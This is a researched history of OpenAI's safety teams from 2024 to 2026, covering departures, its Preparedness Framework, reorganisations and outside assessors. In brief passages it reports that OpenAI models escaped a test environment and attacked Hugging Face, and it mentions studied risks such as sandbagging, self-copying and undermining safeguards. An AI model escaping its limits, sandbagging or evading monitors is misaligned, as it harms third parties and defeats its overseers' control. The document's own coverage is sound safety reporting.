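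Miles Brundage announced his departure on October 23, after more than six years. As senior adviser for AGI readiness, he counseled OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. His teams had started OpenAI's program of inviting outsiders to attack its models before release, and had led the work on its first several system cards. Brundage wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he wanted to be more independent and to publish more freely. He thought some limits on publication were reasonable for a company, "but for me the constraints have become too much".

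OpenAI broke up Brundage's AGI Readiness team at the same time. Its economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and its other members joined various teams. Mission Alignment took over some of its projects. Meyer suggests that losing the economists may have finally prompted Brundage to leave, since his job had been narrowing as OpenAI hired senior policy staff. Brundage did not say so, and OpenAI had offered to support his new work with funding, computing credits and early access to models.

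In the best-known line of his farewell post, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world isn't ready either. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that whether the company was on track to be ready in time was a separate question, though people often cite the line as an indictment of OpenAI. He also welcomed the recent additions to the board and still recommended OpenAI as a place to work. His exit is therefore fairly weak evidence that OpenAI was neglecting safety, but better evidence that a function had disappeared, because no single team took over the job of telling the board how ready the company was.

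In October, Lovely wrote that OpenAI had given Madry's safety responsibilities to another team and effectively deprioritized them. He offered little support for the claim that they were deprioritized, and the o1 results count against it, as does the number of people who shared the work after July. But he has a point about the team's standing, which the extra layer of management lowered even if the tests were just as good.

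### The case for integrating safety with research

Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, made OpenAI's case for integration in their May reply to Leike. They called for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, and stressed learning from actual models over theorizing about future ones.

Several outside AI safety experts agreed, telling The Information that separating Superalignment from other research may have been a mistake from the start, partly because it encouraged an us-versus-them attitude. The Information also wrote that critics had good reason for doubt, since the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. OpenAI kept to its approach and in 2026 put its safety and research teams under a single leader, according to The Next Web.

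The computing dispute weakens the critics' argument that a separate team is better at securing resources. Superalignment had its own leaders and a public pledge, but still lost most of its budget fights. According to Kahn, it needed an influential ally, which an integrated team can also have. But integration can make it easy to put off research on systems that do not exist yet, because that work, unlike testing a model before launch, is not tied to a product schedule.

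How much the departures matter depends partly on how dangerous one expects AGI to be. Goldman's article on them reports that Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng, Stanford's Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, considered the fear of AI as a threat to humanity overblown. They thought in 2024 that AGI was decades away, that AI could help with real existential risks such as climate change and pandemics, and that an obsession with AGI would produce laws that stifled innovation. If they were right, OpenAI could lose half its AGI safety staff with little harm to anyone. But Goldman points out that some of the best methods for controlling current models, including ways to stop them from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons, came from researchers working on AGI safety. Losing those researchers could make OpenAI's products worse even if AGI never arrived.

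## Preparedness and Safety Systems from 2025 to December 2026

The leadership OpenAI gave Preparedness in July 2024 lasted about eight months. In April 2025, Quiñonero Candela announced on LinkedIn that, to get back to building, he had moved to a new role at the company that he jokingly called an internship. He had stepped down from Preparedness weeks earlier without a public announcement, according to Obsolete.

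OpenAI did not name a new head of Preparedness. Obsolete reported that it put the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and its chair in charge of governing the work. The SAG judges evidence from tests that other people run. Heidecke most likely ran them, since the job of head of Safety Systems covered the preparedness evaluations, according to The Next Web. If so, one executive was now directly responsible both for many of OpenAI's safeguards and for measuring how dangerous its models were without them.

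### The 2025 Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on April 15, 2025, reducing the number of grades from four to two. "High" now means that a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" means that it creates an unprecedented kind of risk. OpenAI kept the financial threshold for severe harm but changed the human threshold to thousands of people killed or gravely injured.

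| Rule | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; CBRN; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical; AI self-improvement |
| Release | Only at "medium" or lower after mitigation | From High upward, only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Developing a Critical model | Allowed once safeguards bring the risk down to "high" | Halted until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
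| Testing | Before, during and after training, and at every doubling of effective computing power | Before each release the framework covers, and during development if forecasts justify it |

OpenAI said it dropped "low" and "medium" because they had not affected how it carried out the work. That is fair, since neither grade restricted anything, but the public lost an early warning. In 2024, outsiders could see from o1's "medium" rating in CBRN that the danger was growing. Under the new version, o1 and the weaker GPT-4o would both have been classed only as below High.

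The new thresholds partly address Mowshowitz's complaint that the top two grades were nearly the same. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can make a regulated or new biological threat by itself when connected to the right equipment. OpenAI removed the old "critical" test that overlapped with "high", which was whether a model lets anyone create a known threat. But the 2025 version has no grade for a model that lets an expert develop a new kind of threat that isn't highly dangerous, which the 2023 version rated "high".

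AI self-improvement replaced model autonomy. A model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. It is Critical if it fully automates AI research. One sign of this would be several months in which advances as large as the one from o1 to its successor, o3, took a fifth of the time they did in 2024.

OpenAI moved the rest of the autonomy category, such as a model's ability to survive and copy itself, into new "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. These also include nuclear and radiological threats, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and undermining safeguards. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that usage rules and investigations of misuse would deal with it.

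The more important change was to the evidence OpenAI requires before releasing a model. The 2023 version called for testers to rerun the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI now called that approach "flawed", as Mowshowitz had argued at the time. Under the new version, staff write a Capabilities Report on what the model can do. If the model crosses a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains.

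For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI might argue that the model refuses to write attack code, that monitors would catch users who get around the refusals, or that only trusted customers have access. Each claim needs its own test. For the first, specialists could try to get around the refusals. The SAG then judges whether the safeguards together are sufficient.

This should produce better evidence, but the standard is looser because "Medium" had a written definition, while the SAG and the leadership decide what "sufficiently minimize" means. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and find that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These are real limits, although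 OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the last one.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its testing had to keep up. OpenAI would rely on automated tests, with slower "deep dives" by experts to check that those tests measured the right things. This was a sensible change for a team that had one week to test GPT-4o in 2024. But automated tests measure stand-ins for a dangerous ability, and a deep dive before a particular release depends largely on the SAG asking for one.

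Governance changed less. The leadership still makes the final decision, with or without the SAG's involvement, and the board can still reverse it. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gained a written role in overseeing these decisions. But the 2023 version gave Preparedness specific duties, including a monthly report to the leadership and the board, and the 2025 version mentions neither the team nor the report. Directors can still demand information, but they are no longer promised a regular report. OpenAI could also leave Preparedness without a head, or divide its work, and still follow its own rules.

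### A new head for Preparedness

OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness in December 2025 and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. The post had been empty for most of a year, while OpenAI was preparing for models that might reach the High capability level in cybersecurity. The job was inside Safety Systems, so the team had its own head again but still no longer reported directly to the company's top leadership, as it had under Madry.

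OpenAI also closed Mission Alignment that February, after 16 months, and moved its staff to other teams. Given the team's purpose, the closure probably did little to reduce OpenAI's safety research. Achiam, who had led the team, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July.

Madry left OpenAI in May 2026. *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, Palazzolo's original report of his removal from Preparedness, came out in July 2024, but some reports of his exit date the removal to 2025. The later date would mean that Madry was responsible for the tests of o1 and that he was removed after Weng's exit rather than before it.

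### The July 2026 merger

On July 10, 2026, Wired reported that Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI was putting its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams under Heidecke, became interim head of Safety Systems. Sandhini Agarwal, another former safety team leader, left the same month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

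Gizmodo describes Glaese as already the head of alignment, which fits the guess that she took over alignment after Schulman left in 2024 but does not show when she started. The Next Web calls her new title, vice president of research and safety, a newly created role, but Weng had the same title when she left in November 2024. Weng had run Safety Systems before taking the title, while Glaese came from alignment research.

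Mark Chen, by then chief research officer, gave two reasons for the merger. He told staff that safety work should be integrated with the development of frontier models, so that it would have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He also told Wired that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster than before, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

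Chen's first reason is close to what Altman and Brockman said in May 2024, when they called for a tight feedback loop between safety work and actual models. It differs from what Altman said that July, when he described replacing Madry as part of "unifying our safety work". The 2026 merger went further than that change, which had joined two safety teams, by joining both to research.

Critics objected that safety staff who answer to a research executive have less independence and less leverage to delay a product than staff with a separate chain of command. They are right about leverage, but the loss is smaller than the objection suggests, because no safety team at OpenAI ever had the power to block a release, and being separate did little to protect Preparedness's tests of GPT-4o in 2024. A separate head can, however, take an unwelcome result to the chief executive without first having to convince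 someone who is also responsible for research. After July 2026, Jain had to go through Glaese, at least on the organization chart.

Chen's second reason supports the critics, perhaps more than he intended. If models come out faster, safety staff have less time to object, and it matters more that somebody can insist on a delay. But early involvement may also prevent problems that would otherwise require a delay. Gizmodo noted that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products sooner.

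### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. Earlier that month, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over Preparedness's work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity, according to Constantin's (2026) summary of the report in *OpenAI preparedness team*. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of its planned stock market listing.

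OpenAI denied the report the next day. A spokesperson said the company had not disbanded the team and had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Engadget changed its story and apologized. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change was that Scandinaro was no longer head of Preparedness. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

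The two accounts differ mainly over the word "disbanded". In both, testing continues under specialists in each subject, and Preparedness no longer has its own head. Engadget's article still refers to "staff cuts", but Constantin writes that nobody appears to have lost a job, which is consistent with OpenAI's denial. OpenAI may well be right that the team still exists, but the team no longer had a head six months after the company filled the post.

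Greg Brockman defended the change as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Constantin's main concern was that no single team now saw the whole picture. OpenAI presumably expected Jain, who oversaw all three subjects, to do so. But Jain also ran the rest of OpenAI's safety work, whereas Madry's only job had been to look at catastrophic risk.

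The three subjects OpenAI listed are the tracked categories of the 2025 framework. In its statement, OpenAI did not say who was responsible for the research categories, such as sandbagging and undermining safeguards. Those dangers are the most likely to be missed when work is divided among specialists, and the Hugging Face attack combined skill at hacking with a failure to stay within limits. Alignment researchers, who also report to Glaese, seem to have handled some of this work, so the gap may be smaller than the list suggests.

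### The first "Critical" rating

OpenAI continued to rate models under the framework. On September 1, 2026, two weeks after denying that it had disbanded Preparedness, the company announced that its Astra model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had warned earlier that Astra might reach this level and ran more tests before deciding.

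This is the best evidence that the testing survived the July changes. Staff gathered enough evidence to justify the highest grade, and the leadership accepted it even though it required the company to build stronger safeguards. In 2024, Preparedness had not given any grade that had consequences for a release.

The rules that follow from the rating are less reassuring. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model rated Critical, the highest grade, until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before it had such a model, but its September announcement still linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI therefore seems to have worked out what a Critical rating required at about the time it was preparing to release the first model with that rating.

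### Staff complaints and outside assessors

David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3. He argued that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices.

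Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson had led transparency work on the safety team. He was at the company for three and a half years, through every reorganization since 2023. He and Chen agreed that OpenAI was releasing models very quickly. Chen saw this as a reason to bring safety staff closer to development, while Robinson wanted AI companies to work as cautiously as nuclear plants. His complaint closely resembles what safety staff said about GPT-4o in 2024, which suggests that reorganizing the teams had not solved the lack of time for safety work.

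The same month, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers. A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the SSC, the SAG and the company's Mission Advisory Council in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they believed they had acted within the scope of their jobs and the norms of the time. They denied leaking to the press and wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

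The letter gives only one side of an employment dispute, so it is better evidence of how the work was organized than of whether the firings were fair. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni worked on that investigation and on tests for misalignment. They wrote that the company was making up its policies for the investigation as it went along. Balesni had also talked with board members about limits on models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. At least some directors were therefore hearing directly from researchers, although OpenAI had not promised such contact when it removed staff from the SSC in 2024.

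The three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company. On November 16, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce were starting a pilot. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. This partly answers the objection about independence, because the assessors do not work for Glaese. But these evaluations do not include the tests of dangerous capabilities that determine a model's grade, which remained with Jain's staff.
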